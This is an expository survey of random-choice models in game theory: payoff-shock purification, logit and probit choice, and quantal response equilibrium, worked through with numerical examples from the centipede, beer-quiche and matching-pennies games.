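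Now suppose there are small shocks and Row unexpectedly continues. She may have a large shock that favors the ending in which Column stops, in which case her move is no evidence of what she would do later. Or she may have a large shock that favors the final ending, and then she will continue again. If Column thinks the chance that she will continue again is above 1/3, he should continue too, because his expected payoff from continuing exceeds 2. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe show that he cannot rule this out in general, even if the shocks are independent and arbitrarily small. Whether he should continue depends on which shocks are more likely to be large.

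Their results therefore differ with the shocks that one requires an equilibrium to survive:

| Requirement | Result in the centipede game |
|---|---|
| Purifiable with some sequence of independent shocks | Backward induction qualifies, and other profiles may too |
| Purifiable with every sequence of independent shocks | Backward induction fails |
| Purifiable with some sequence in which each player's shocks are identically distributed | Only backward induction qualifies |
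| Purifiable with every such sequence | Backward induction qualifies |

In all the additional profiles in the first row, the first player still stops immediately. These profiles can differ from backward induction only in what players would do after an unexpected move, so the analyst's choice of shocks affects the explanation of the outcome more than the outcome itself. When payoffs have no special ties and everyone sees all earlier moves, the ambiguity arises only if some player moves more than once along a path. Otherwise, backward induction survives every sequence of shocks and no other profile survives any.

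Identical shock distributions help in the centipede game because they limit how Column can explain Row's decision to continue at her first move. If he almost always stops, Row will almost never reach the final ending, so a shock to her payoff there would have to be very large to make her continue at the start. A moderate shock to her payoff at the nearer ending would be enough.

A similar comparison settles the *beer-quiche game*. Row is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only she knows which. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Column sees her choice and decides whether to fight, which he wants to do only if she is weak. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. In a common version, having her preferred breakfast is worth 1 to Row and avoiding a fight is worth 2. In one equilibrium both types choose beer, and in another both choose quiche. In each, Column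 would fight if Row made the other choice.

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that identically distributed shocks can purify the equilibrium where both types choose beer, but not the one where both choose quiche. In the quiche equilibrium, a strong type would lose 1 by switching to beer and getting into a fight, while a weak type would lose 3. A smaller shock is enough to make a strong type switch, and strong types are also more common, so a beer drinker is probably strong. Column should therefore not fight a beer drinker, and strong types then all prefer beer.

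In the beer equilibrium, a weak type would lose 1 by switching to quiche and a strong type would lose 3. Column's threat to fight makes sense if small shocks are so much more likely than large ones that most quiche eaters are weak, even though there are more strong types. Small normally distributed shocks satisfy this condition. If the distributions could differ between endings, large shocks could instead be made more likely for weak types who choose beer, and the argument against the quiche equilibrium would no longer apply.

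Many theorists reject the quiche equilibrium for a similar reason without using payoff shocks. Under a rule called D1, Column attributes an unexpected choice to the type that would gain from it under the wider range of responses. But in general, symmetric purification is neither stronger nor weaker than D1, and it does not support *forward induction*, which treats an unexpected move as a deliberate sign of what the player intends to do next.

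## Logit choice and other models of random choice

Harsanyi let the payoff shocks shrink to zero, and in the limit their distribution usually stops mattering. If the shocks keep a fixed size, their distribution affects every probability the model predicts, so the modeler has to choose one. The most common distribution leads to *logit choice*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Psychologists and economists developed this rule for one person choosing from a list of options, with no opponent.

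### From comparing tones to choosing options

People who compare the same two tones several times do not always judge the same one to be louder. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that this happens because each tone produces a sensation equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and the person names the tone with the larger sensation. People therefore pick a much louder tone nearly every time, and pick each of two similar tones about equally often. Thurstone provisionally assumed that the noise was normally distributed. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) quotes his suggestion that others might try "triangular and other forms".

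In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started instead from a condition on the choice probabilities themselves. He required the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. If someone picks coffee twice as often as tea when there is nothing else to drink, they should still pick coffee twice as often as tea when there is also milk. Luce proved that choices satisfy this condition exactly when each option i has a positive weight vᵢ and the person chooses it with probability

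vᵢ / (sum of the weights of all the available options).

With weights of 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 1 for milk, the person picks coffee half the time and each of the other drinks a quarter of the time.

Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block introduced both ideas to economics in 1960. They showed that noisy values of Thurstone's kind can produce any choice probabilities that follow Luce's rule. In the general version, which economists call a *random utility model*, each option has an ordinary payoff uᵢ plus a random shock, and the person chooses the option with the highest total.

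McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains why random payoff shocks appealed to economists. One person who draws new shocks for every choice produces the same choice frequencies as a population with fixed but different tastes, in which each person chooses once and maximizes their payoff in the ordinary way.

### Deriving logit from payoff shocks

Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that shocks with a *Gumbel*, or double exponential, distribution give Luce's rule. Such a shock is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The distribution has a single peak, a longer tail on the right, a mean of about 0.577 and a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64.

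Suppose option i has a total payoff of uᵢ + Xᵢ/λ, where the Xᵢ are independent standard Gumbel variables. Each shock Xᵢ/λ then has variance π²/(6λ²) and a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ. In the notation of the disturbed games, the shock size ε is 1/λ. The mean of the shocks does not affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option's payoff.

Yellott's proof that these shocks lead to logit takes four steps:

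1. Multiplying every total by λ does not change which is largest, so we can compare the numbers λuᵢ + Xᵢ.
2. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y, which exceeds y with probability e⁻ʸ. If vᵢ stands for exp(λuᵢ), then λuᵢ + Xᵢ equals log(vᵢ/Yᵢ). The best option is therefore the one with the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ.
3. Yᵢ/vᵢ exceeds t with probability exp(−vᵢt). It behaves like the waiting time until an alarm rings, where alarm i rings at an average rate of vᵢ, and the person chooses the option whose alarm rings first.
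4. The probability density of alarm i ringing at time t is vᵢ exp(−vᵢt), and each other alarm j is still silent at that time with probability exp(−vⱼt). Multiplying these together and integrating over all t gives vᵢ/(v₁ + … + vₙ).

The probability of option i is therefore

exp(λuᵢ) / (exp(λu₁) + … + exp(λuₙ)),

which is Luce's rule with weights exp(λuᵢ). With only two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends on the gap d between their payoffs and equals 1/(1 + exp(−λd)). Each additional unit of payoff multiplies the odds by exp(λ).

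The table gives the probability of choosing the better of two options when the gap is 1. The last column is for the *probit* model, which uses normal shocks with the same variance as the Gumbel shocks.

| λ | Standard deviation of each shock | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.41 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

At λ = 0 the person chooses each option half the time, and as λ grows the probability of the better option approaches 1.

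### Logit and probit

Probit is Thurstone's original model. For two options, it gives the better one a probability of Φ(d/(σ√2)), where σ is the standard deviation of each shock and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If we choose the scales to bring the logit and probit probabilities as close together as possible, instead of matching the variances, the probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. An experimenter would therefore need a great many choices between two options to tell the models apart.

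Logit and probit differ more for large mistakes. At λ = 1 and a payoff gap of 10, a person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices under logit, but only about twice in 100 million under probit with the same variance. With three or more options, logit keeps its simple formula, while probit requires integrals that McFadden in 1976 found impractical for more than four options.

With two options, shock distributions other than the Gumbel can produce exactly the logit probabilities, because the shocks affect the choice only through their difference. Yellott proves that with three or more options, Gumbel shocks are the only independent and identically distributed shocks that produce these probabilities.

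He also gives a reason why the Gumbel distribution might be special. Suppose someone can take one drink, and the options grow from one coffee, one tea and one milk to k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of taking coffee should not change. With Gumbel shocks it stays the same, because the largest of k shocks has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by log(k)/λ for every drink.

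With normal shocks, the choice probabilities change with k, the number of cups of each drink. The largest of many normal shocks varies less from one occasion to the next than a single shock does, so the ordinary payoffs count for more. If coffee's ordinary payoff is 1 higher than tea's and the shocks are standard normal, a person offered one cup of each picks coffee 76% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as k grows. Yellott shows that, among independent and identically distributed shocks, only the Gumbel distribution keeps the probabilities the same for every k.

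### Expected payoff plus entropy

The second derivation does not use shocks. Suppose the person chooses the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ directly, to maximize

(p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ) + H/λ,

where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) is the *entropy* of the choice. Entropy measures how random the choice is. It is 0 if the person always picks the same option, and reaches its maximum of log n if all n options are equally likely.

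At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to each pᵢ must be the same:

uᵢ − (log pᵢ + 1)/λ = a constant.

Therefore log pᵢ equals λuᵢ plus a constant, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(λuᵢ), which is logit again. No option has probability zero, because the slope of the entropy term is infinite at zero.

With payoffs of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the logit probability of choosing the better option is 0.731. The expected payoff is then 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, for a total of 1.313. Always choosing the better option gives a total of 1, and mixing evenly gives 1.193.

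Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, state the result another way. Among all mixtures that earn at least a given expected payoff, logit has the highest entropy, and λ is the rate at which a player trades entropy for payoff. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, logit gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its expected payoff is 1.575, and every other mixture that earns at least that much has lower entropy.

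Entropy is one of many terms that would keep the probabilities away from zero. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study the general case and point out that Harsanyi's term was the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. He used it to prove that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. If we add this term, with weight 1, to the expected payoff from two options worth 1 and 0, the person chooses the better option with probability 0.618. Large mistakes are much more common than under logit. When the payoffs differ by 10, the person still chooses the worse option 9% of the time.

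### One formula, several explanations

Both derivations give the same probabilities, so several explanations fit the same choices. The person may have private payoff shocks, as in Harsanyi's games, or may miscalculate the payoffs. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) note that economists more often attribute the noise to hidden variables than to bounded rationality.

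The entropy term allows other explanations. A person may like to randomize. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe a person who is unsure of the true payoffs and randomizes to guard against the worst case. In Mattsson and Weibull (2000), *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, carrying out an intended choice takes effort, and the person accepts some errors because avoiding them isn't worth the effort. Logit can also arise when learning about the payoffs takes effort and the options look alike beforehand.

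An analyst who knows only how often the person chooses each option cannot tell which explanation is right, but the explanations have different implications for how well the person is doing. The table again uses payoffs of 1 and 0 at λ = 1, where the person picks the worse option 27% of the time. The shocks have mean zero, and the cost of effort is zero for someone who chooses completely at random.

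| Explanation | Why the person picks the worse option | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff shocks | It is better on that occasion | 1.313 |
| Calculation errors | The person thinks it is better | 0.731 |
| Taste for randomizing | The person enjoys the variety | 1.313 |
| Cost of avoiding errors | More care would not be worth the effort | 0.620 |

The first and third results are equal because the entropy term, H/λ, is exactly the average shock to the chosen option. A person who sees the shocks before choosing tends to pick options with favorable ones, and H/λ is the average value of those shocks.

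These differences affect whether advice helps. An adviser who always picks the option with the higher ordinary payoff would raise the expected payoff from 0.731 to 1 for a person who miscalculates, but would lower it from 1.313 to 1 for a person with payoff shocks.

Observing choices from different lists of options only partly helps to distinguish random payoff shocks from the maximization of expected payoff plus a term like entropy. Fudenberg and colleagues show that some choice patterns fit only the first explanation and others fit only the second. Logit fits both, so even a perfect fit between logit and observed behavior is not evidence that Harsanyi's explanation, random payoff shocks, is the right one. Other kinds of evidence might settle the question. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some subjects randomize deliberately, which shocks alone would not explain.

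### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's condition has the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Formally, if options x and y both appear in lists A and B, then

P(x from A) / P(y from A) = P(x from B) / P(y from B).

Under logit, both ratios equal exp(λ(uₓ − uᵧ)), which does not depend on the other options.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that this gives too much probability to options that are nearly the same. The standard example, which Bierlaire uses in *Nested logit*, concerns a commuter who can travel by car or by bus. Both take equally long, and travel time is all that matters, so logit gives each a probability of 1/2. Now the bus company paints half its buses red and the other half blue, and the analyst lists them as separate options:

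| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Either bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before painting | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| After painting, logit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After painting, plausible answer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With ten bus colors, logit would predict that ten out of eleven commuters take a bus. Its predictions were correct when we added cups of coffee, tea and milk because every drink had the same number of copies, but here only the bus has copies.

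The problem comes from assuming that the shocks are independent. Someone who prefers the bus today because it is raining will prefer it in either color, so the two buses should share most of their shock. Logit instead gives each bus a separate shock, which makes it more likely that the commuter will prefer at least one of them to the car.

McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color and trim, and shows that the problem extends beyond logit. If people split evenly between any two of these options, they must value all three equally on average. Any rule that depends only on those averages and treats all the options alike gives each a probability of 1/3. Probit with independent shocks therefore fails in the same way, as does a model that replaces entropy with a different penalty.

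Correlating the buses' shocks solves the problem. Suppose the three shocks are normal with equal variances, and the car's shock is independent of the other two. If the buses' shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of taking the car is 0.385. It rises to 0.449 at a correlation of 0.9 and to 1/2 when the buses always have the same shock. Bierlaire's remedy is *nested logit*, which groups similar options and lets their shocks be correlated. In a common version, the probability of taking the car is 1/(1 + 2^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 this is ordinary logit, and as θ approaches 0 the probability approaches 1/2.

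But the analyst then needs to know how strongly the shocks are related, which payoff records may not show. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, give the example of a retailer who tries several prices over time. The retailer sees the profit only at the price charged, so the records show how much profits vary at each price, but not whether a good day at one price would also have been a good day at another.

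The condition has no effect when a player chooses from a single list of two options, as each player does in the pennies game and the coordination game. In games with more actions, the way an analyst lists them can matter. A later section returns to duplicated actions.

### Constants, units and λ

Adding the same amount c to every payoff multiplies every weight exp(λuᵢ) by exp(λc). This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities stay the same. A $10 participation fee would therefore not change the choice probabilities of a subject who follows logit in dollar payoffs.

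The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. If λ is 1 when payoffs are in dollars, a gap of $1 gives the better option a probability of 0.731. In cents the gap is 100, so λ must be 0.01 to describe the same behavior. Bland and Turocy therefore describe λ as having units of inverse utility. A value of λ can be interpreted only with the payoff scale, and λ = 5 in one experiment need not mean more accurate choices than λ = 1 in another.

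Raising the stakes is different from changing the units. If the experimenter doubles every prize and λ stays at 1 per dollar, the gap becomes $2 and the probability of choosing the better option rises to 0.881. Whether λ would stay the same is an empirical question. If the payoff shocks came from how people feel that day, larger prizes should not change them or λ. But if the shocks came from calculation errors that grew in proportion to the amounts, λ would halve and the choice probabilities would stay the same.

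Goeree and colleagues contrast logit with the simplest version of Luce's rule, in which the weights are the expected payoffs. If two options have expected payoffs of 2 and 1, the better one has probability 2/3. Multiplying both payoffs by 10 leaves this probability unchanged, but adding 10 to both lowers it to 12/23, or about 0.52. Probabilities under the simple rule therefore depend on the zero point of the payoff scale but not on its units, and the reverse is true of logit.

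The dependence on the zero point is a serious drawback in game theory, because payoffs that represent attitudes to risk have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the player's preferences. The simple rule also fails if payoffs can be negative. With payoffs of 1 and −0.5, it would give the better option a probability of 2. Exponential weights solve both problems. The probabilities still depend on the unit in which payoffs are measured, but adjusting λ can offset a change of unit.

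Logit also gives the same probabilities whether we analyze unrelated decisions together or separately. Suppose someone makes two choices at once, each between payoffs of 2 and 1, and receives the sum. Under logit, the weight of a pair of options with payoffs u and w is exp(λ(u + w)), which equals exp(λu) × exp(λw), the product of their separate weights. Under the simple rule, which makes probabilities proportional to payoffs, the better option has probability 2/3 in each choice alone. If we treat the four combinations as options, with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 2, this probability falls to 7/12.

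This property is a reason to use logit beyond its convenient formula. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) require that players can treat unrelated games separately and are less likely to choose actions with lower expected payoffs. They show that these requirements lead to Nash equilibrium or to the logit form of quantal response equilibrium. Payoffs must be in the same units in every game because the argument adds them across games.

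## Quantal response equilibrium: noise that does not vanish

The models in the previous section describe one person choosing among options with fixed payoffs. In a game, an action's expected payoff depends on how often the other players choose each of their actions, and their choices may be noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, therefore look for choice probabilities at which every player responds noisily and correctly anticipates the others' noisy responses.

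### The definition

A *quantal response function* turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into choice probabilities. Logit choice is one example. A *quantal response equilibrium*, or QRE, is a profile of mixed strategies p that satisfies

pᵢ = Rᵢ(uᵢ(p)) for every player i,

where uᵢ(p) lists the expected payoffs of player i's actions when the others play according to p, and Rᵢ is player i's quantal response function. If we replaced Rᵢ with a best response, this would be the definition of Nash equilibrium.

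Players in a QRE have correct expectations about one another, as in a Nash equilibrium, but they sometimes choose inferior actions. These errors are rarer when they reduce the player's payoff more, whereas Selten's trembles can be equally likely regardless of the loss.

Because the players anticipate each other's errors, the errors also affect incentives. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's article that shows this. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are the same numbers with the opposite sign:

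| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays A3 and Column plays B3. If Column always played B3, Row's payoff would be 1 lower from A2 than from A3, and 2 lower from A1. Under logit choice with λ = 1, she would then play A2 24% of the time and A1 9%. In the logit QRE at λ = 1, however, she plays A2 only 2% of the time and A1 16%. Column plays B2 about 16% of the time, and Row loses 15 if she plays A2 against B2.

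### Existence

Every finite game has a QRE if the quantal response functions are continuous. The proof is the same as for disturbed games. The players' responses to any profile of mixed strategies form a new profile, which changes continuously with the original. Some profile therefore maps to itself, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

The theorem does not guarantee that a game has only one QRE. In the coordination game, the logit version has a single QRE at λ = 1, in which each player chooses B with probability about 0.2. At λ = 5 it has three, in which the probability of B is almost 0, about 0.73 and about 0.99.

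### The relation to disturbed games

McKelvey and Palfrey derive quantal responses from payoff shocks. Each of a player's actions has its own shock, and the player chooses the action with the highest sum of payoff and shock. Haile and colleagues list the conditions under which this is fully rational behavior: shocks must be independent across players, each player must see only their own, and the ordinary payoffs and shock distributions must be common knowledge. Under these conditions, a QRE is exactly an equilibrium of a disturbed game. For example, the equilibria of the pennies game with uniform shocks are also QREs for the response functions those shocks generate.

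If the shocks are instead errors in calculating payoffs, the players do not maximize their actual payoffs, so they are not in an equilibrium of a disturbed game.

McKelvey and Palfrey also give a player one shock for each of her own actions, whereas Harsanyi's general model gives her a separate shock for each combination of all players' actions. Suppose Row had independent normal shocks, with standard deviation 1, to Up-Left and Up-Right. Her shock to Up would be their average, weighted by the probabilities of Left and Right, with standard deviation √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the probability of Left. This is 0.71 if Column mixes evenly and 1 if he always plays Left, so Row's choices would be noisier against some opponents than against others, even if the expected payoffs were the same. With McKelvey and Palfrey's shocks, the noise does not depend on how Column plays, so Row's expected payoffs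 alone determine her choice probabilities.

The more important difference is in purpose. Harsanyi let the shocks shrink to zero because he wanted to justify the mixed equilibrium of the original game. McKelvey and Palfrey wanted to describe how people play, so they kept the noise positive and estimated its size from data.

### The pennies game with logit noise

In the pennies game, Up is ahead by 5q − 1 and Left is ahead by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of Up. A logit QRE therefore solves

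p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(5q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

These equations have no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve them easily. As with uniform shocks, the two response curves cross only once, so each λ has one solution.

| Precision λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.294 |
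| 5 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.205 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The probability of Left falls steadily towards its Nash value as λ grows. The probability of Up rises to about 0.73, near λ = 1.4, and then falls back to one half. When λ is small, Row hardly responds to her payoffs. When λ is large, both players respond strongly, and Column plays Left so rarely that Up has almost no advantage.

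Researchers usually estimate λ by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose that in 100 rounds Row plays Up 70 times and Column plays Left 30 times. These choices are about six times as probable at λ = 2 as at λ = 1, and about sixteen times as probable at λ = 2 as at λ = 5. The maximum likelihood estimate is about 2.1.

### Why Row's own payoff matters

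In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time whether she gets 1 or 4 at Up-Left. Column plays only his best action unless he is indifferent, and he is indifferent only if Row mixes evenly. In a QRE, Column mixes even when one of his actions is better, so Row doesn't have to keep him indifferent.

Suppose Row's payoff at Up-Left is 1. Both players then mix evenly at every λ. If that payoff rises to 4, with λ = 1, and Column keeps mixing evenly, Up's expected payoff exceeds Down's by 1.5 and Row plays Up 82% of the time. Column responds by playing Right more often, but his response is gradual, so he still plays Left 39% of the time instead of the 20% in Nash equilibrium. Up's advantage is then 0.95, and Row plays it 72% of the time. If her payoff at Up-Left were 9, she would play Up 89% of the time.

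Under any rule that makes better actions more likely, Row must play Up more than half the time. If she played it half the time or less, Left would be at least as good for Column as Right, so he would play Left at least half the time. Up's expected payoff would then exceed Down's by at least 1.5, so Row would play Up more than half the time, a contradiction. Because she plays Up more than half the time, Right is better for Column, so he plays Left less than half the time. Row plays Up more often than Down only if Up is the better action, which requires Column to play Left with probability above 1/5. The logit solutions in the table, from λ = 0.5 to λ = 10, all satisfy these bounds.

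### Regular quantal response equilibrium

That argument used only one property of the response functions, and not the logit formula. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, build a more general theory in this way. They call a quantal response function *regular* if it has four properties:

- *Interiority.* Every action has positive probability.
- *Continuity.* The probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of the expected payoffs.
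- *Responsiveness.* If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the probability of that action rises.
- *Monotonicity.* An action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

A regular QRE is an equilibrium in which every player's response function is regular. Goeree and colleagues prove, for a game much like the pennies game, that raising Row's payoff at Up-Left always makes her more likely to play Up and Column less likely to play Left. The higher payoff shifts Row's response curve towards Up. Column plays Left less often when Up is more likely, so the two curves cross at a higher probability of Up and a lower probability of Left.

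Payoff shocks do not guarantee monotonicity. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal shocks with mean zero. The shock to the worst option has a variance of 10, while the other two have variances of 0.01. The worst option is chosen about 26% of the time because its shock is sometimes very large. The middle option is almost never chosen, although its expected payoff is higher than the worst option's. Goeree and colleagues show that monotonicity holds if the shocks are *interchangeable*, meaning that swapping the shocks of any two actions leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent shocks with a common distribution are interchangeable, and so are some correlated ones. Without a restriction of this kind, a QRE can fit any choice frequencies (discussed in a later section).

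Interiority also requires that the shocks can be arbitrarily large. The uniform shocks in the earlier examples are bounded, so an action has probability zero if its expected payoff is far enough below another action's. The equilibria with uniform shocks are QREs in McKelvey and Palfrey's sense, but the response functions are not regular.

### Response functions that no additive shock can produce

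Some quantal response functions do not come from adding shocks to payoffs. Luce's ratio rule, for example, makes choice probabilities proportional to expected payoffs, so adding the same constant to every payoff can change the probabilities. Choices based on additive shocks depend only on payoff differences, so no distribution of such shocks can generate the rule. An equilibrium based on the rule is not in general an equilibrium of a disturbed game of Harsanyi's kind.

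The ratio rule gives the pennies game an exact solution. Up earns 4q and Down earns 1 − q, while Left earns 1 − p and Right earns p, so the equilibrium conditions are

p = 4q/(1 + 3q)

q = 1 − p.

The solution is p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. Up then earns 4/3 and Down earns 2/3, while Right earns 2/3 and Left earns 1/3, so each player chooses the better action twice as often as the worse one.

Goeree and colleagues defend such rules because additive shocks may be unrealistic. People seldom make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies, but they may easily do so when hundreds of dollars are at stake. If the shocks multiply payoffs instead of adding to them, and the logarithms of the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, choices follow a version of Luce's rule in which the weights are powers of the expected payoffs.

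In a single small game, though, the two kinds of rule can be impossible to tell apart. The ratio-rule equilibrium of the pennies game is also a logit equilibrium if Row has λ = 1.04 and Column has λ = 2.08. Goeree and colleagues show that in their version of matching pennies, any regular QRE is also a logit QRE for some choice of each player's precision.

### Games with several stages

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) define the *agent quantal response equilibrium* for games in which players move more than once. It treats a player's decisions at different points as made by separate agents with the same ordinary payoffs but independent shocks. Each agent responds to the expected payoffs of the available actions, given the noisy choices that everyone, including the player's own later agents, will make afterwards.

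If everyone sees all earlier moves, we can solve such a game backwards. In the short centipede game described earlier, stopping at the three decision points gives Row and Column payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), and continuing to the end gives them (2, 4). With logit choice at λ = 1:

| Decision | Payoff from stopping | Expected payoff from continuing | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
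| Row's last | 3 | 2 | 0.731 |
| Column's | 2 | 1.81 | 0.548 |
| Row's first | 1 | 1.23 | 0.442 |

Under backward induction without noise, everyone stops at every decision point. Here, with noise, Row continues more often than not at the start. Column might continue by mistake, which would give Row much more than stopping now, and Column's expected loss from that mistake is small because Row might then continue by mistake too. As Goeree and colleagues point out in their later primer, the noise also makes every decision point reachable. The players can therefore always use the laws of probability to interpret the moves they have seen, and the theory needs no extra assumptions about how they would interpret moves that never happen.

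The agent version can give different predictions for game trees that many theorists regard as equivalent. Suppose a player chooses among payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. If she chooses among all three at once, logit at λ = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now suppose she first decides whether to take the 2, and chooses between 1 and 0 only if she declines. She has the same three plans with the same payoffs. But her later agent picks the 1 with probability 0.731, so declining has an expected payoff of 0.731, and her earlier agent takes the 2 with probability 0.781. The probabilities of 1 and 0 fall to 0.160 and 0.059.

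The difference arises because the earlier agent ignores the later agent's shocks. Someone who expected to see new payoff shocks before the later choice, and to benefit from them, would value that choice at 1.313 instead of 0.731, by the calculation with mean-zero shocks in the previous section. She would then take the 2 with probability 0.665, and the two trees would give the same prediction.

Whether the difference is a fault depends on the purpose of the theory. *Invariance*, the principle that equivalent trees should have the same solution, is attractive for perfectly rational players, but real people may respond to the order in which they face decisions. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the agent version's departures from invariance match some results of a 1994 experiment by Andrew Schotter and co-authors, in which people played games that differed only in ways that should not matter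 under invariance.

One could instead apply the ordinary definition to complete plans for the game, but this quickly becomes impractical because a player with 30 two-way decisions has over a billion plans. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) describes computing the logit QRE of a multi-stage game as generally intractable and develops a variant for such games.

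### Treating separate games separately

Regular QRE permits many response functions, yet nearly all applications use logit. Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a reason for this choice that does not start from QRE at all. They consider any *solution concept*, meaning a rule that assigns one or more mixed-strategy profiles, called solutions, to every finite game with a given number of players. They then impose three requirements:

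- *Expectation-monotonicity.* In every solution, an action with a strictly higher expected payoff is at least as likely as an action with a lower one.
- *Bracketing.* Suppose the players play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. If they take a solution of each game and choose independently in the two, the result is a solution of the combined game.
- *Anonymity.* Renaming the players renames the solutions in the same way.

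They prove that the solutions under any concept meeting the three requirements must all be Nash equilibria or all be logit QREs with the same λ. The concept does not have to include every such equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, for example, meets the requirements but excludes some Nash equilibria.

The proof starts with a test game in which one player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 and the others have no choice to make. If the player never takes the 0, then every solution of every game must be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that in some game's solution the player sometimes chooses an action a, although another action b earns 0.1 more. When eleven copies of that game are combined with the test game, choosing b in every copy and the 0 in the test earns 0.1 more in total than choosing a in every copy and the 1 in the test. But the better plan has probability zero, because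 it includes the 0, while the worse one has positive probability, which violates expectation-monotonicity.

Now suppose the player sometimes takes the 0. By similar arguments with many copies, Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that every action in every game has positive probability and that actions with equal expected payoffs are equally likely. Let o(x) be the odds that a player chooses a payoff of x over 0, which is the probability of taking x divided by the probability of taking 0. Combine three such choices, with payoffs of x, y and x + y. Taking x and y but not x + y earns the same total as taking only x + y, so these two plans have the same probability. Because the player makes the three choices independently, it follows that

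o(x + y) = o(x) × o(y).

If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 must give 27 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is therefore proportional to the gap, with λ as the constant.

The result extends to any game. If two actions have expected payoffs u and w, we can combine the game with a choice between u − w and 0. Choosing the first action and 0 earns u in total, as does choosing the second action and u − w. These two plans are equally likely, so the odds of the first action against the second equal the odds of u − w against 0, which are given by the logit formula exp(λ(u − w)).

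Probit, another regular rule, can make the better of two plans less likely. If its shocks have the same variance as logit's at λ = 1, a person picks a payoff of 1 over 0 with probability 0.709 and 2 over 0 with probability 0.865. Suppose someone chooses between 1 and 0 twice and between 2 and 0 once, all independently. The probability of taking both 1s but not the 2 is 6.8%, and the probability of taking only the 2 is 7.3%, although both plans earn 2. Raising one of the 1s to 1.01 makes the plan with both 1s better, but it is still less likely.

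Bracketing is a weak requirement in one respect, since it also allows solutions in which people link their choices in unrelated games. Sandomirskiy and colleagues also cite an experiment by James Bland in which most subjects treated games separately even when this was not optimal. A more doubtful consequence is that λ must be the same in every game. Sandomirskiy and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber rejected this. Dropping anonymity lets λ differ between players, but each player's λ must still be the same in every game.

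Expectation-monotonicity is also open to question, because it assumes that only the average payoff matters. Sandomirskiy and colleagues replace it with *distribution-monotonicity*, which compares two actions only if one gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every possible payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. The solutions then have the same two forms, but players best respond or logit respond to a different summary of each action's payoffs. The summary must be an average, with fixed weights, of terms of the form

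(1/a) log E[exp(aX)],

where X is the action's random payoff and E stands for the expected value. As a approaches zero, this term becomes the ordinary expected payoff. Negative values of a give more weight to bad outcomes, and positive values give more weight to good ones. In the extreme cases, the term is the lowest or the highest possible payoff.

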